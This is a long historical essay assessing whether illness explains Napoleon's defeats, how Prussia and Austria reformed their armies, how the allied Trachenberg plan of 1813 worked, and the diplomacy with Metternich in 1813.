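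Illness may have affected how Napoleon commanded more than it affected this one choice. A general who stays in his chair has to rely on reports, and at Borodino many of them were out of date when they reached him. Tolstoy mocked historians who blamed Napoleon's cold, writing that by their reasoning the valet who forgot his waterproof boots was the saviour of Russia. Even a complete victory might not have made Alexander negotiate, so the fever cannot explain much of the campaign's failure.

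### The day after Dresden

On 28 August 1813, the day after his victory at Dresden, Napoleon followed the retreating allies towards Pirna. Selin's *The Battle of Dresden* reprints an account by a soldier, Jean-Roch Coignet, who says that Napoleon was about to enter the town when he began to vomit from fatigue and had to go back. General Vandamme went on into the Bohemian hills and lost most of his corps at Kulm on the 30th. One argument is that if Napoleon had stayed with the pursuit, he would have noticed that Vandamme was alone and sent him help.

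Coignet was serving at headquarters, but his memoirs did not appear until the early 1850s, nearly forty years later, and "fatigue" was a soldier's guess at the cause. He also says that Napoleon soon recovered with a little rest. This weakens the case for blaming the illness for Vandamme's defeat at Kulm, which came two days after Napoleon fell ill. Kulm is roughly 50 kilometres from Dresden, and a courier could get there in six or seven hours. A recovered Napoleon could have asked where Vandamme's support was and sent an order in time.

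He had also arranged the pursuit before he fell ill. Savary, the police minister, says in his *Memoirs of the Duke of Rovigo* (1828) that Napoleon sent three corps along the Pirna road, with Vandamme leading, Marshal Saint-Cyr behind him and Marshal Marmont in the rear. Savary was in Paris and wrote about fifteen years afterwards, so he was not a witness. If he is right about the orders, Vandamme was meant to have support, but it did not keep up with him. Napoleon was also receiving bad news at about this time from Silesia, where Macdonald had lost a battle on the 26th, and that would have drawn a healthy commander back to Dresden too.

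The illness probably made some difference, because if Napoleon had been on the road to Kulm, he could have sent the marshals new orders within the hour. But it was a short stomach upset, so it isn't evidence of a lasting decline.

### The complaints of June 1815

There are more diagnoses for Waterloo, but the witnesses are less reliable. The main witness is Napoleon's brother Jérôme, who commanded a division there. According to Ropes, Jérôme and one of the staff surgeons told the historian Adolphe Thiers that Napoleon had a bladder complaint, but Napoleon's valet, Marchand, denied it. Thiers published this in 1862, 47 years after the battle. *Napoleon at Waterloo*, from the American Urological Association's history museum, gives a different version of what Jérôme told Thiers. It says Jérôme spoke of the bladder at around the time of the battle, but later confessed to Thiers that the real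 trouble was haemorrhoids, which he had been embarrassed to mention.

The illness is supposed to have delayed the French attack on 18 June, which began no earlier than late morning. The usual explanation for the delay, however, is that the guns could not move on sodden ground. According to the AUA's account, officers saw Napoleon fall asleep at the table after breakfast, perhaps drugged with laudanum, and someone had to wake him at eleven. In 1870 General Gudin, who had been a page in 1815, said that Napoleon shut himself away all morning and came down the ladder from his bedroom when it was nearly noon. Ropes rejects Gudin's story, partly because the house had no such ladder.

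Stronger evidence that Napoleon was active on the morning of Waterloo comes from Charras, a hostile French historian who wanted to show him as inactive and so had no motive to invent activity. Charras wrote that Napoleon studied the ground after eight o'clock, watched the troops deploy between nine and half past ten, and dictated his order of battle before eleven. The French medical paper Le Quotidien du Médecin describes a similar morning, in which Napoleon had slept less than four hours, spent the early hours on reconnaissance and was radiant at breakfast, where he gave himself 90 chances in 100 of winning.

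The testimony of Marshal Soult, Napoleon's chief of staff in 1815, is harder to dismiss because he saw Napoleon at close quarters every day. Soult later told the British historian William Napier that Napoleon's genius seemed as fresh as ever at some moments, while at others he was apathetic. As an example of the apathy, he said that Napoleon fought at Waterloo without examining the enemy's position himself, and trusted a report by General Haxo. But Soult had done his own job poorly in that campaign and had some interest in sharing the blame, and his example conflicts with the reconnaissances that Charras describes.

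In *The Surgeon's Blade*, a surgeon's account of Napoleon's health, Mick Crumplin (2018) considers Napoleon below his best but "still very capable". He thinks Napoleon's haemorrhoids are beyond dispute and made riding uncomfortable. He also thinks Napoleon was exhausted and sometimes dozed on the field.

### What doctors can diagnose from a distance

Faure (2025), in *Napoleon Bonaparte*, counts about 40 diseases that earlier studies have attributed to Napoleon and proposes one more, trench fever. Faure starts from a letter of January 1789 in which Napoleon told his mother about a recurring fever, but calls the diagnosis speculative.

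The Waterloo diagnoses rest on much later material. Welling, Wolff and Dozois (1988), in *Piles of defeat*, find considerable indication of painful thrombosed haemorrhoids, which contain a blood clot. Apart from Victor Hugo's novel *Les Misérables*, the works they cite date from 1895 onwards. They presented the paper to a society of colon and rectal surgeons, while urologists have argued for cystitis, an inflammation of the bladder. Each specialty has favoured a condition in its own field, though Napoleon may have had both.

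The autopsy of May 1821 is much firmer evidence, but it took place six years after Waterloo and almost nine after Borodino. It found small stones in Napoleon's bladder, which could explain painful urination, but nobody can tell when they formed. Crumplin suggests that bilharzia, a parasitic disease common in Egypt, might have caused them. If Napoleon did catch it there in 1798, he already had it when he won at Austerlitz and Jena.

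The stomach disease that killed him probably came too late to contribute to his fall. *The gastric disease of Napoleon Bonaparte* (2021), a review of the autopsy reports by an international group of pathologists, says the findings strongly suggest a malignant tumour. *Gastric Cancer in History* dates his recurrent fever, pain and vomiting to the last two years of his life, from about 1819. The vomiting near Pirna in 1813 could in theory have been an early sign, but a man with advanced stomach cancer then would not have lived until 1821.

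Even the accounts of Napoleon's doctors on St Helena need careful reading. *Illness and Death of Napoleon*, a study of their papers, finds that what they published after his death often contradicts the daily reports they wrote while treating him. The British government wanted the world to think he was well. Since the doctors who treated him changed their accounts, a brother's decades-old memory of a bladder complaint doesn't deserve much confidence.

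### The sick days nobody remembers

All three episodes come from famous failures or missed chances, which is where historians have looked. Napoleon was sometimes ill or injured during successful campaigns too. Talleyrand, his foreign minister, describes in his memoirs a violent seizure at Strasbourg in the autumn of 1805, just as Napoleon was leaving to encircle Mack at Ulm. Crumplin notes that a spent bullet injured his ankle at Regensburg in April 1809, during one of his most successful weeks. If he had lost either campaign, historians would probably cite the seizure or the injury as evidence of his decline.

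Three bad days prove little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that Napoleon was unwell on one day in ten throughout his career. He would then have been unwell at about four of the 43 battles in Arsht's data, and the chance of his being unwell at three or more would be roughly 82 per cent. To show that illness mattered, historians would also need to know his health on the days of his victories, and no such record exists.

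### What he could still do

Napoleon reached Paris from Russia on 18 December 1812. Wolseley writes that by 25 April 1813 he could take the field with a new army of 140,000 men, in addition to about 40,000 under Eugène on the Elbe. Napoleon drew veterans from Spain, turned whole regiments of marines into infantry, and built the new units around officers who had survived Russia. Wolseley concedes that equipping an army was simpler then, when a tree felled one day could be made into a gun carriage the next. Even so, he thinks Napoleon's genius and capacity for work had never been more conspicuous. That judgment is odd in a book about the decline of Napoleon's powers, and it is hard to reconcile with a lasting mental decline.

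In February 1814, at 44, Napoleon won four battles in five days of winter marching. Ségur described him as breaking down in 1812, but Ropes cites his vigour in 1813 and 1814 as evidence against this. A defender of the ill-health thesis can reply that the malady came and went. This reply preserves the thesis but abandons the claim of steady deterioration, leaving only the few days for which someone reported symptoms.

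Napoleon's worst decisions also fit the thesis poorly. He was 38 and at the height of his powers when he took the Spanish crown from its king in 1808, and none of the usual accounts blames his health. He prepared the invasion of Russia for more than a year, so a fever or a sleepless night cannot explain it. In both cases he chose the wrong goal while working as hard as ever.

The long halts of 1812 are better evidence of failing energy than any of the reported illnesses. Napoleon stayed 18 days at Vilnius, which Wolseley finds impossible to explain away, then four at Glubokoye, 16 at Vitebsk and about 35 in Moscow. He was halted for about 73 of the 117 days between crossing the Niemen and leaving Moscow. In 1805 he had needed only 26 days to get from the Rhine to Mack's surrender. But his supply wagons were far behind at Vilnius, his army was collapsing from hunger and heat at Vitebsk, and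 in Moscow he was waiting for Alexander to answer. A younger Napoleon might have left Moscow sooner, but he could not have marched starving horses much faster.

### Decline, overconfidence or harder tasks

Wolseley himself ends up relying on another explanation, that Napoleon owed his destruction mostly to "overweening confidence in himself and in his luck". Every earlier great victory had brought Napoleon a quick peace on his own terms, so he expected a victory near Smolensk to do the same and made no plan for failure. Overconfidence accounts well for Spain, Russia and the cheerful breakfast before Waterloo, but not for Borodino, where critics say he was too cautious.

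The other rival explanation is that he was as able as before but had more to do. By the autumn of 1813 he was directing far more corps than in 1805, against three armies at once, with many of his best subordinates dead or elsewhere. A commander whose ability had not changed would make more mistakes under that load, and they would look like decline.

Comparing tasks of similar size helps separate Napoleon's personal decline from the growing difficulty of his campaigns. If he had declined, he should have done worse late in his career even with a small army in a compact area. But in February 1814, when he had about 30,000 men with him against a scattered enemy, close to the scale of his first campaign in Italy, he moved as fast as he had at 26. His correspondence also appears to have grown between 1806 and 1813, which suggests that his energy had not declined. Harder tasks therefore explain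 more of his weaker performance in 1813 than decline does.

Napoleon seemed less alert in Belgium in 1815 than on the Danube ten years earlier, although his task was smaller. Ropes gives him about 124,600 men, a much smaller force than he had taken to the Danube, and he had only two enemy armies to watch, both within a few days' march. Age alone does not explain the change, because Wellington was three months older than Napoleon and Blücher was 72. Fatigue and pain are plausible causes, and they would support the human-limits reading. But he had also lost Berthier, who had turned his decisions into orders for almost twenty years, and replaced him with Soult, who was inexperienced in the job. Slow or vague orders from Soult would look much the same as slow thinking by a tired Napoleon, and the surviving testimony is too late and too partisan to distinguish them.

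## How his enemies learned: Prussian reform and the allied plan of 1813

In 1815 Napoleon had nobody trained to take over from Berthier, his former chief of staff. The Prussians he fought that June did not depend on a single chief of staff, because since 1806 they had been training staff officers who could replace one another. They had changed much else about their army, and Austria and Russia had changed much about theirs. In July 1813 the three powers and Sweden agreed on a plan of campaign that did not require any allied general to be Napoleon's equal.

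### What Prussia changed after Jena

Prussia lost two battles on 14 October 1806 and most of its army in the weeks that followed. No one took firm control after Brunswick fell, and whole units gave up without a fight. The garrison of Stettin, about 5,000 men, surrendered to a few hundred French cavalry. Messman (2020), in *The Austrian Army in the War of the Sixth Coalition*, puts the total loss at roughly 165,000 men. Many Prussian officers evidently did not know what to do once orders stopped coming.

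In July 1807 King Frederick William III set up a commission to reorganise the army under Gerhard von Scharnhorst, a Hanoverian farmer's son who had been Brunswick's chief of staff. August von Gneisenau, who had defended the port of Kolberg against the French, and Hermann von Boyen worked with him, and Clausewitz was his assistant. Apart from the staff, they changed four things:

- Officer selection. The king dismissed many of the officers who had failed in 1806. An order of August 1808 opened commissions to men with enough education in peacetime, or with courage and quick judgment in war. Regiments still had a say in whom they accepted, so noblemen kept most of the posts.
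- Mixed brigades. Infantry, cavalry and guns now trained together in permanent brigades. In 1813 several brigades made up a corps on the French pattern.
- Trained reserves. Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men in 1808. Each infantry company therefore sent five trained men home every month and took in five recruits. Later writers made this system famous, but Messman says that it trained only about 36,000 men in all.
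- The Landwehr. On 17 March 1813 the king decreed a national militia. It provided most of Prussia's troops that autumn.

Scharnhorst also opened a staff school in Berlin in 1810, and the army paired its senior commanders with trained chiefs of staff. Unlike Berthier, a Prussian chief of staff helped make the decisions. This suited Blücher, who led from the front and was loved by his soldiers. According to Sked, he was barely literate, understood little about maps and at times believed he was pregnant with an elephant. Gneisenau did the planning. Clausewitz expected a military genius to combine intellect and temperament in one person, but the Prussians could get something similar from two men, and could replace either of them. When Scharnhorst, Blücher's chief of staff, received a wound at Lützen that later killed him, Gneisenau took over.

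These reforms had not produced a large army by the spring of 1813. *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* counts 127,394 Prussian regulars at the start of the war, of whom only 65,675 had enough training to take the field. Apart from a few battalions, the Landwehr was not ready until August, after Prussia had trained it during the summer armistice.

### Austria and Russia

Austria had to preserve the core of a larger army within the 150,000 men that the peace of 1809 allowed. Its military budget also fell, from more than 250 million florins in 1809 to 47 million in 1811, although a currency reform explains part of the drop. Joseph Radetzky, one of Austria's ablest staff officers, advised the emperor to save the parts of the army that took longest to train. The army therefore kept its officers and sergeants and sent ordinary soldiers home, where officials kept track of their addresses. Some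 infantry companies shrank to 60 men.

When Napoleon demanded an Austrian corps for the invasion of Russia, the Austrians built it from twenty skeleton regiments. He remarked that five or six full regiments would have been enough. Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, replied that most of the army's units were like this. That was true, but using them also meant that Austria could later fill up twenty regiments instead of five or six.

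In May 1813 Radetzky wanted at least 120,000 men to defend Bohemia and could count on about 77,000. By August, according to Messman, Austria had 298,000 men in fully mobilised units. About 60,000 of them had become ready in the last weeks of the armistice. Austria also used its Landwehr better than in 1809, when it had fought in separate battalions. Each battalion now served in a regular regiment under that regiment's colonel.

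Russia began forming permanent divisions of infantry, cavalry and artillery in 1806. As minister of war from 1810, Barclay de Tolly grouped them into corps, and regulations of 1812 set out the duties of an army's chief of staff. The Russian soldiers who had survived the 1812 campaign also had more experience than most of the men Napoleon raised to replace his losses.

### The Prussian legend

For more than a century, German historians described 1813 as the year a people rose under Prussia's leadership and threw off Napoleon. Sked warns that this legend exaggerates the popular uprising and leaves out Austria and Russia. Students and educated young men, the heroes of the story, made up only about a tenth of the Landwehr units, while 80 to 90 per cent of the men were peasants, day labourers and minor officials. Most other German states were still fighting on Napoleon's side that summer. Even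 Blücher's army, the legend's most celebrated, had more Russians (66,490) than Prussians (38,484).

Sked wants to restore Austria's reputation, and he sometimes gives Prussia too little credit. He quotes an Austrian historian who dismisses the Landwehr as barefoot men in linen suits, some with only pikes, who nearly all scattered during Blücher's retreats in August. But Prussians did most of the fighting in the two battles that saved Berlin. Messman, who also argues Austria's case, describes the Prussians as fiercely patriotic and thinks the Landwehr fought creditably.

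Whether these peasants were enthusiasts or conscripts matters less than their governments' new ability to arm so many of them. Frederick William distrusted his reformers, and the Austrian emperor was uneasy about arming his subjects, but both copied the French Revolution's mass army without losing control of their people.

### Why a breakthrough was worth less

The new organisation also changed how much one brilliant stroke could achieve, which Messman explains by comparing Napoleon's battles with those of the eighteenth century. Frederick the Great's enemies fought in long, continuous lines that were very hard to repair once broken, so a bold general could beat a much larger army by breaking through in one place. At Hohenfriedberg in 1745, ten squadrons of Prussian cavalry rode through one gap and rolled up both lines of Austrian infantry.

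By 1813 armies fought in depth. They kept most of their men out of range in columns and sent them in as the front line tired or gave way. On the third day at Leipzig, Marshal Ney drove the Russian general Langeron's troops out of the village of Schönefeld in a sudden charge. In a linear army that might have started a rout. Langeron let his fugitives run back through the gaps between his reserves, waited until the French were in disorder, and then drove them out.

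This helps explain why Clausewitz's exceptions to the two-to-one rule, Rossbach and Leuthen, both date from 1757. When both sides had reserves and knew how to use them, a general could still win by spotting the right place and moment, but the win usually gained him less, and the side with more reserves could try again.

### Three armies and one rule

The allies had little reason for confidence that summer. Napoleon had just driven the Russians and Prussians back more than 200 miles in a month, as Leggiere (2015) notes in *Trachenberg and Reichenbach*. The allies had no general who had shown he could defeat Napoleon, so they looked for a way to win that did not require one.

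They divided their forces into three armies, for which *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* gives these figures:

| Army | Commander | Men | Main contingents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemia | Schwarzenberg | 220,000 | Austrians, Russians, Prussians |
| Silesia | Blücher | 105,000 | Russians, Prussians |
| North Germany | Bernadotte | 140,000 | Prussians, Russians, Swedes |

A fourth army, under the Russian general Bennigsen, was on its way from Poland. The allies deliberately mixed nationalities in their armies so that Napoleon could no longer beat one country's army before its partners could help, as he had often done. Mixing also made it harder for a government to leave the war, because its troops were scattered among its allies.

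The plan put the three armies in a wide arc around Napoleon's forces in Saxony and Silesia, and gave all of them the same rule:

1. The army that Napoleon attacks in person retreats and draws him after it.
2. The other two advance against his flanks and supply lines and attack the forces he has left under his marshals.
3. If he turns on one of them, that army retreats and the first one comes back.
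4. When hunger, marching and defeats have weakened him enough, all the armies close in for one great battle.

Napoleon still had interior lines and could reach one enemy before the others, but he could not make that enemy stay and fight. The rule also suited the allies' poor communications. Messengers between allied headquarters had to ride around Napoleon's army, but a commander could decide whether to advance or retreat without waiting for a message, by finding out whether the emperor was in front of him.

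### Who thought of it

History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813* lists Bernadotte, Boyen and the Russian general Toll among several people who claimed credit for the plan. Tsar Alexander, Frederick William and Bernadotte met at Trachenberg, in Silesia, on 9 July and agreed on a first version on 12 July. It was fairly aggressive. Blücher was not to risk a major battle unless he had a very strong position, but the other armies were to march towards Napoleon's main army. The Austrians then insisted that all three armies avoid him, and the allies accepted the change at Reichenbach on 19 July. History of War's *Convention of Reichenbach, 27 June 1813* explains that some books confuse this military agreement with the diplomatic one signed there three weeks earlier. In separate talks at Reichenbach, Britain agreed to pay Russia £1,333,334 towards the cost of 160,000 troops.

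Sked argues that the allies used Radetzky's plan. Radetzky gave his draft to Schwarzenberg on 7 July, before the Trachenberg meeting, and saw no reason to change it afterwards. The Russians and Prussians accepted it without debate, probably because they wanted Austria in the war as soon as possible. Sked relies partly on Radetzky's own notes, in which Toll comes to agree with him. But the dates support Sked's argument, as does an order in which Barclay told Blücher of two separate plans.

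The central idea was older than either text. In May the Russians and Prussians had agreed that whichever army Napoleon did not attack should advance at once. General Moreau, the victor of Hohenlinden, advised Alexander along much the same lines after joining him that summer. He told the tsar to "expect a defeat whenever the Emperor attacks in person" and to fight Napoleon's lieutenants instead. Moreau and Bernadotte had both been French generals and knew the marshals well. By 1813 many of Napoleon's opponents saw that his army was much weaker where he was not present.

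Prussian historians later called the plan timid and old-fashioned. Clausewitz would have preferred to use the allies' superior numbers for an early decisive battle. Radetzky was not sure they had them. In his draft of 7 July, as Messman reports it, he put the French at 450,000 men and the allies at 405,000. In June he had written that the purpose of every operation was to annihilate the enemy. He wanted a decisive battle as much as his critics did, but only after Napoleon had lost enough men.

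### A commander who wins and still loses

A small model shows how an army could beat a better general by following the rule. Its numbers are only illustrative, though its victories are close in size to those of August and September 1813.

In each round, Napoleon marches against one army and brings it to battle with probability c. If it fights, he wins with probability p, and the winner gains 30,000 men on the loser, counting the difference between their losses. Meanwhile two of his deputies each fight another allied army. Each deputy wins with probability q, and the winner gains 15,000. Napoleon's expected gain per round is

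c × (2p − 1) × 30,000 + 2 × (2q − 1) × 15,000.

Suppose Napoleon wins nine battles in ten and his deputies win one in four. The formula then becomes 24,000 × c − 15,000, so he comes out ahead only if he can force a battle in more than 62.5 per cent of the rounds.

| Case | Napoleon's gain per round |
|---|---|
| The allies always fight him | +9,000 |
| They fight him one time in five | −10,200 |
| The same, but he never loses a battle | −9,000 |
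| The same as the second case, but his deputies win half their battles | +4,800 |
| The same as the second case, but only one deputy has to fight | −2,700 |
| The same as the second case, but a second Napoleon replaces one deputy | +2,100 |

In the model, Napoleon's own skill matters only when the allies fight him. If they mostly refuse, making him unbeatable saves 1,200 men a round, while making his deputies average saves 15,000. He could also regain his advantage by threatening something the allies would not give up, since they would then have to fight him.

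The model leaves out the harm that retreating does to an army, which was considerable for untrained militia. It also holds only if a retreating army stays together, which the Prussians had failed to do in 1806. The plan therefore depended on the reforms.

### From Grossbeeren to Dennewitz

Fighting resumed in mid-August. Blücher had at first refused any plan that required him to retreat, but when Napoleon attacked him on the river Bober on 21 August, he fell back for four days. Schwarzenberg crossed into Saxony on the 22nd and made for Dresden, Napoleon's main supply base. Napoleon turned back to save it, leaving about 100,000 men in Silesia under Marshal Macdonald. Over the next two weeks, four of his subordinates lost battles. *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* gives the losses in this table.

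| Battle | French commander | French losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossbeeren, 23 August | Oudinot | over 3,000 | over 1,000 |
| Katzbach, 26 August, and the retreat to 1 September | Macdonald | 30,000 | under 1,000 on the first day |
| Dresden, 26–27 August | Napoleon | 10,000 | 38,000 |
| Kulm, 29–30 August | Vandamme | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney | 21,500 | 9,700 |

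Oudinot was marching on Berlin, but difficult terrain split his army among three routes. At Grossbeeren, south of the city, the Prussian general Bülow beat the Saxon corps in the centre before much help could reach it. The loss was small, but Oudinot retreated all the way to Wittenberg, on the Elbe.

Napoleon had told Macdonald to push Blücher back and then take a defensive position. Macdonald was still advancing when Blücher, who had guessed that Napoleon was gone, turned round and advanced too. They met in pouring rain beside the river Katzbach. The allies drove the French off a plateau into ravines and flooded streams, and three days later the French lost a division that had been cut off by the high water.

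At Dresden the allies broke their rule of avoiding battle with Napoleon himself. According to History of War, their plan did not cover what to do if he waited for them to move first, and his brief pause at the start of the campaign encouraged them to risk a general offensive. Marshal Saint-Cyr was holding the city with one corps. By the usual account, the allied leaders learned on 26 August that Napoleon had arrived and began to argue about calling off the attack, but their troops advanced before they had decided. The next day Napoleon, with 135,000 men against 215,000, crushed the allied left, which a swollen stream had separated from the centre. Moreau, who had advised against this kind of battle, was fatally wounded by a cannonball as he stood near the tsar.

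Vandamme's pursuit then ended in disaster at Kulm, in the Bohemian hills. A Russian corps held him there on the 29th. The next day Kleist's Prussians, who had been retreating from Dresden by another road, came over the ridge behind him, partly by luck. The allies captured Vandamme and 82 guns.

Napoleon now meant to lead the march on Berlin himself, but Blücher was pressing Macdonald so hard that Napoleon had to go east instead. Ney, who had replaced Oudinot in command, never received word of the change. He marched to meet the emperor and ran into the Prussians at Dennewitz. In the middle of the battle he ordered Oudinot's corps from his left to his right, and the left collapsed.

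Together the four subordinates lost about 57,000 more men than their opponents, twice the difference in losses in Napoleon's favor at Dresden. The allied figure for the Katzbach covers only one day, so the real gap was somewhat smaller.

### Leipzig

By early September Napoleon had lost 150,000 men since the armistice ended, and another 50,000 were sick. About 90,000 of the losses came in the battles in the table, and the rest came from smaller fights, hunger, desertion and exhaustion. His conscripts had marched back and forth between the Elbe and the Bober in heavy rain, through a part of Saxony that had no food left. "The army is no longer fed," he wrote. The allies suffered too, but they could draw supplies from Brandenburg, Silesia and Bohemia.

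In mid-September Schwarzenberg proposed that Bennigsen's fresh army replace Blücher's in Silesia, and that Blücher guard the mountain passes while the other armies met at Leipzig, across Napoleon's road to France. Blücher declined and offered instead to march north and join Bernadotte. On 3 October he forced a crossing of the Elbe at Wartenburg, and Bernadotte followed. Napoleon struck north to cut them off from Berlin. They escaped west, closer to Schwarzenberg, and Napoleon concentrated his army at Leipzig.

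Napoleon's best chance at Leipzig came on 16 October, the first day of the battle, before all the allies had arrived. He attacked Schwarzenberg south of the city and gained ground but did not break through. Blücher attacked in the north, which kept Marshal Marmont's corps from joining Napoleon. The 17th was mostly quiet, but Napoleon did not use it to get away, and Bennigsen and Bernadotte arrived in time for the general attack on the 18th. Most of the Saxon troops changed sides that afternoon. By evening the French were running out of ammunition, and they began to retreat during the night.

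The French had only one good road west, over a bridge across the river Elster. On the 19th the engineer officer responsible for blowing it up had gone off and left a corporal in charge. The corporal saw enemy skirmishers nearby and lit the fuse while troops were still crossing. At least 15,000 unwounded men were trapped. Marshal Poniatowski drowned in the river, and Macdonald swam across.

Sked counts 361,000 allied troops against 202,000 French over the four days, both higher than Clausewitz's figures, and puts allied losses at 54,000 and French losses at 60,000. Without the men trapped by the bridge explosion, Napoleon would have lost fewer than the allies. The explosion is as clear a case of friction as any in his career, but when it happened he was already retreating from a battle he had lost because he was badly outnumbered.

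### The marshals, Berlin or the plan

Better marshals would have helped a great deal, and Davout, who was near Hamburg with about 30,000 men, would probably have done better than Oudinot or Ney. But Napoleon shared the blame for the defeats, because he had left Ney without news and Vandamme without close support. Even if all those battles had been draws, he would still have lost tens of thousands of men to hunger and marching.

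Berlin was the wrong objective. Napoleon committed about 100,000 men to the march on it, counting Davout's, hoping to relieve his garrisons on the Oder and get behind the allies. The British military historian Petre, whose view Messman reports, thought that since 1809 Napoleon had come to care more about places than about destroying armies. The Prussians would fight for Berlin, so the march could have given Napoleon the battle that the allied plan denied him, but Oudinot was in command when that battle came. Some of the 100,000 were needed to watch Bernadotte, but half of them might have made Napoleon's victory at Dresden decisive.

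The allied plan was the most important of the three causes, because it made the other two worse. In earlier campaigns Napoleon had left detachments under his marshals, and he usually beat the main enemy army before the marshals' mistakes mattered. In 1813 he could not win in time, so he needed his deputies to win repeatedly. When he set out to correct the Berlin operation himself, Blücher's advance in Silesia drew him away.

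The allies had adapted to the fact that Napoleon, like any commander, could command in only one place at a time. They still needed large numbers and plenty of room to retreat. A single army of 100,000 men following the same rule would have given up half of Germany without hurting him.

According to History of War, the final campaign did not really follow the plan, because Blücher pushed for all the armies to unite against Napoleon. Radetzky had warned on 14 September that the combined armies would be "a helpless colossus". But both versions of the plan ultimately aimed at the enemy's headquarters, and the allies dropped the rule about avoiding Napoleon once they greatly outnumbered him, roughly as Radetzky had intended in July.

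### Quarrels at allied headquarters

The allies came closest to splitting up after Bautzen, before they had a plan. Barclay wanted to take the Russian army into Poland for six weeks' rest, leaving the Prussians to follow or face Napoleon alone. Alexander overruled him and kept the army near the Austrian border. If he had not, Austria would have had a much weaker reason to join them.

In the autumn, the Army of Bohemia had three monarchs at its headquarters, each with his own military advisers. Alexander wanted the supreme command and sent orders to Russian generals without telling Schwarzenberg, the army's commander. Schwarzenberg complained to the Austrian emperor that the Russian general Barclay had "no sense at all of obedience". Schwarzenberg's own orders reached the corps commanders late or in contradictory versions, and he nearly resigned. By Sked's count, he got his way in only nine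 of 17 councils of war.

These quarrels did most harm at Dresden, where one army had to act quickly under several leaders. They mattered less to the campaign as a whole, because the three armies were far apart and had to do little more than retreat and advance at the right times to follow the rule. Blücher could act on his own judgment for weeks and still roughly follow the plan.

Leipzig needed closer cooperation, and there an argument among the allies helped. Schwarzenberg wanted to send much of his army into the marshy ground between the rivers Elster and Pleisse, but Alexander refused to let the Russians go there. Schwarzenberg sent a smaller Austrian force instead, which got stuck and achieved little. The Russians fought on the open ground to the east, where Napoleon made his main attack.

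## War aims, refused peace offers and the coalition

Despite their quarrels, the allies of 1813 stayed together until they had beaten Napoleon, which no earlier coalition had managed. According to balance-of-power theory, a lasting coalition should have formed sooner. In that theory, states combine against any state strong enough to dominate them, because each fears being the next victim.

Napoleon's enemies mostly fought him in turn. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805, Austria did so in 1806 and 1807, and neither Prussia nor Russia helped Austria in 1809. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that Napoleon threatened Europe at least as much as the Soviet Union did after 1945, but that states combined against the Soviet Union and did not combine against him until 1813. They reject the usual explanation, that the Cold War had two great powers and Napoleon's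 Europe had several, because they think that in both periods power was spread among more than two states and there was one obvious threat.

Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, presents their explanation as a game and then disputes it. In the game, France either threatens a continental power or offers it a reward, and that power either joins a coalition or stays out. The table ranks the results for the continental power from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

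| What happens | Without active British leadership | With it |
|---|---|---|
| It joins, and France offers a reward | 4 | 2 |
| It stays out, and France offers a reward | 3 | 3 |
| It stays out, and France threatens | 2 | 1 |
| It joins, and France threatens | 1 | 4 |

In both versions, France does better by threatening. Without Britain, a threatened state prefers to stay out of the coalition. Rosecrance and Lo add that Napoleon's repeated victories made his threats believable, so governments settled for the tolerable result of standing aside and taking what he offered. In Whiteneck's second column, the state prefers to join, because he assumes that British money and troops make joining safe. But Britain paid Austria in 1805 and 1809, and Austria lost both times.

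Whiteneck's historical objection is better. Austria left the war after Marengo and Hohenlinden and again after Austerlitz, and Russia left after Friedland. They made peace because they had lost their armies, not to profit by joining the winning side. This objection does not explain Prussia's neutrality in 1809, when Whiteneck wrongly says Prussia declared war, or the choices of the rulers of Bavaria and Württemberg, who gained land and royal titles by siding with France. Defeat, fear and reward all kept states from uniting against France, and until 1812 most of them were willing to accept French dominance.

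The historian Paul Schroeder, on whose work Rosecrance and Lo rely, argues in *The Transformation of European Politics 1763–1848* (1994) that the other powers could have tolerated French strength if it had come with limits, but that Napoleon treated each settlement as the starting point for his next demand. Within months of making peace with Britain in 1802, for example, he annexed Piedmont and occupied Parma. Whiteneck replies that the other powers had opposed a France stretching to its "natural frontiers" (the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees) since Louis XIV, whoever ruled it. In November 1813, however, the allies offered Napoleon those frontiers.

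### Dresden and Prague, June to August 1813

In early 1813 Austria was still formally Napoleon's ally. It had signed a treaty with him in March 1812, and he had married Emperor Francis's daughter in 1810. Metternich wanted to end French control of central Europe but feared that Russian control would replace it, so he presented Austria as an armed mediator.

Austria proposed the armistice that Napoleon signed at Pläswitz on 4 June, which was at first to last until 20 July. Sked thinks only this mediation saved the Russians and Prussians after Bautzen. They had promised each other at Kalisch in February not to make a separate peace, so Napoleon's best hope of dividing his enemies was to keep Austria from joining them.

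Voglmayr (2023), in *Adelsdiplomat gegen Soldatenkaiser*, a Vienna thesis on Metternich's diplomacy, lists the minimum terms that Austria, Russia and Prussia agreed at Reichenbach in late June:

- Napoleon would give up the Duchy of Warsaw, his Polish satellite state, for the three powers to divide.
- Prussia would get back its borders of 1806.
- Austria would recover Illyria, on the Adriatic coast.
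- Hamburg and Lübeck would be free cities again.

If Napoleon refused, Austria would join the war and fight for a much longer list of aims, including the independence of Germany, Italy, Holland and Spain.

Metternich and Napoleon talked alone in Dresden for more than eight hours on 26 June. Accounts from the two sides conflict on whether Metternich named any terms. Metternich reported to Francis that night that he had declined to discuss terms and had only asked Napoleon to accept or refuse Austrian mediation. Fain, Napoleon's secretary, wrote that Metternich demanded half of Italy as well as Poland, Spain, Holland, Switzerland and the Confederation of the Rhine, Napoleon's league of German states.

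Caulaincourt left a third version. Price (2012), in *Napoleon and Metternich in 1813*, points out that he took it down from Napoleon's words a few hours after the meeting, and that historians had almost ignored it since its publication in 1933. In it, Metternich suggests giving up Warsaw, the Confederation and Switzerland and rebuilding Prussia. Voglmayr trusts the report to Francis and dismisses the long French lists as propaganda. That charge fits Fain's account, published in the 1820s, better than Caulaincourt's private notes, though Caulaincourt knew only what Napoleon told him about the meeting.

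Metternich reported that Napoleon would not give up an inch of ground, though he might let Russia have part of Warsaw. Austria would get nothing because it had not beaten him, and Prussia would get nothing because it had betrayed him. In the French accounts, Napoleon offered Austria Illyria if it stayed neutral, and accused Metternich of taking British bribes. On St Helena he admitted that it had been a serious mistake to insult a man he was trying to win over.

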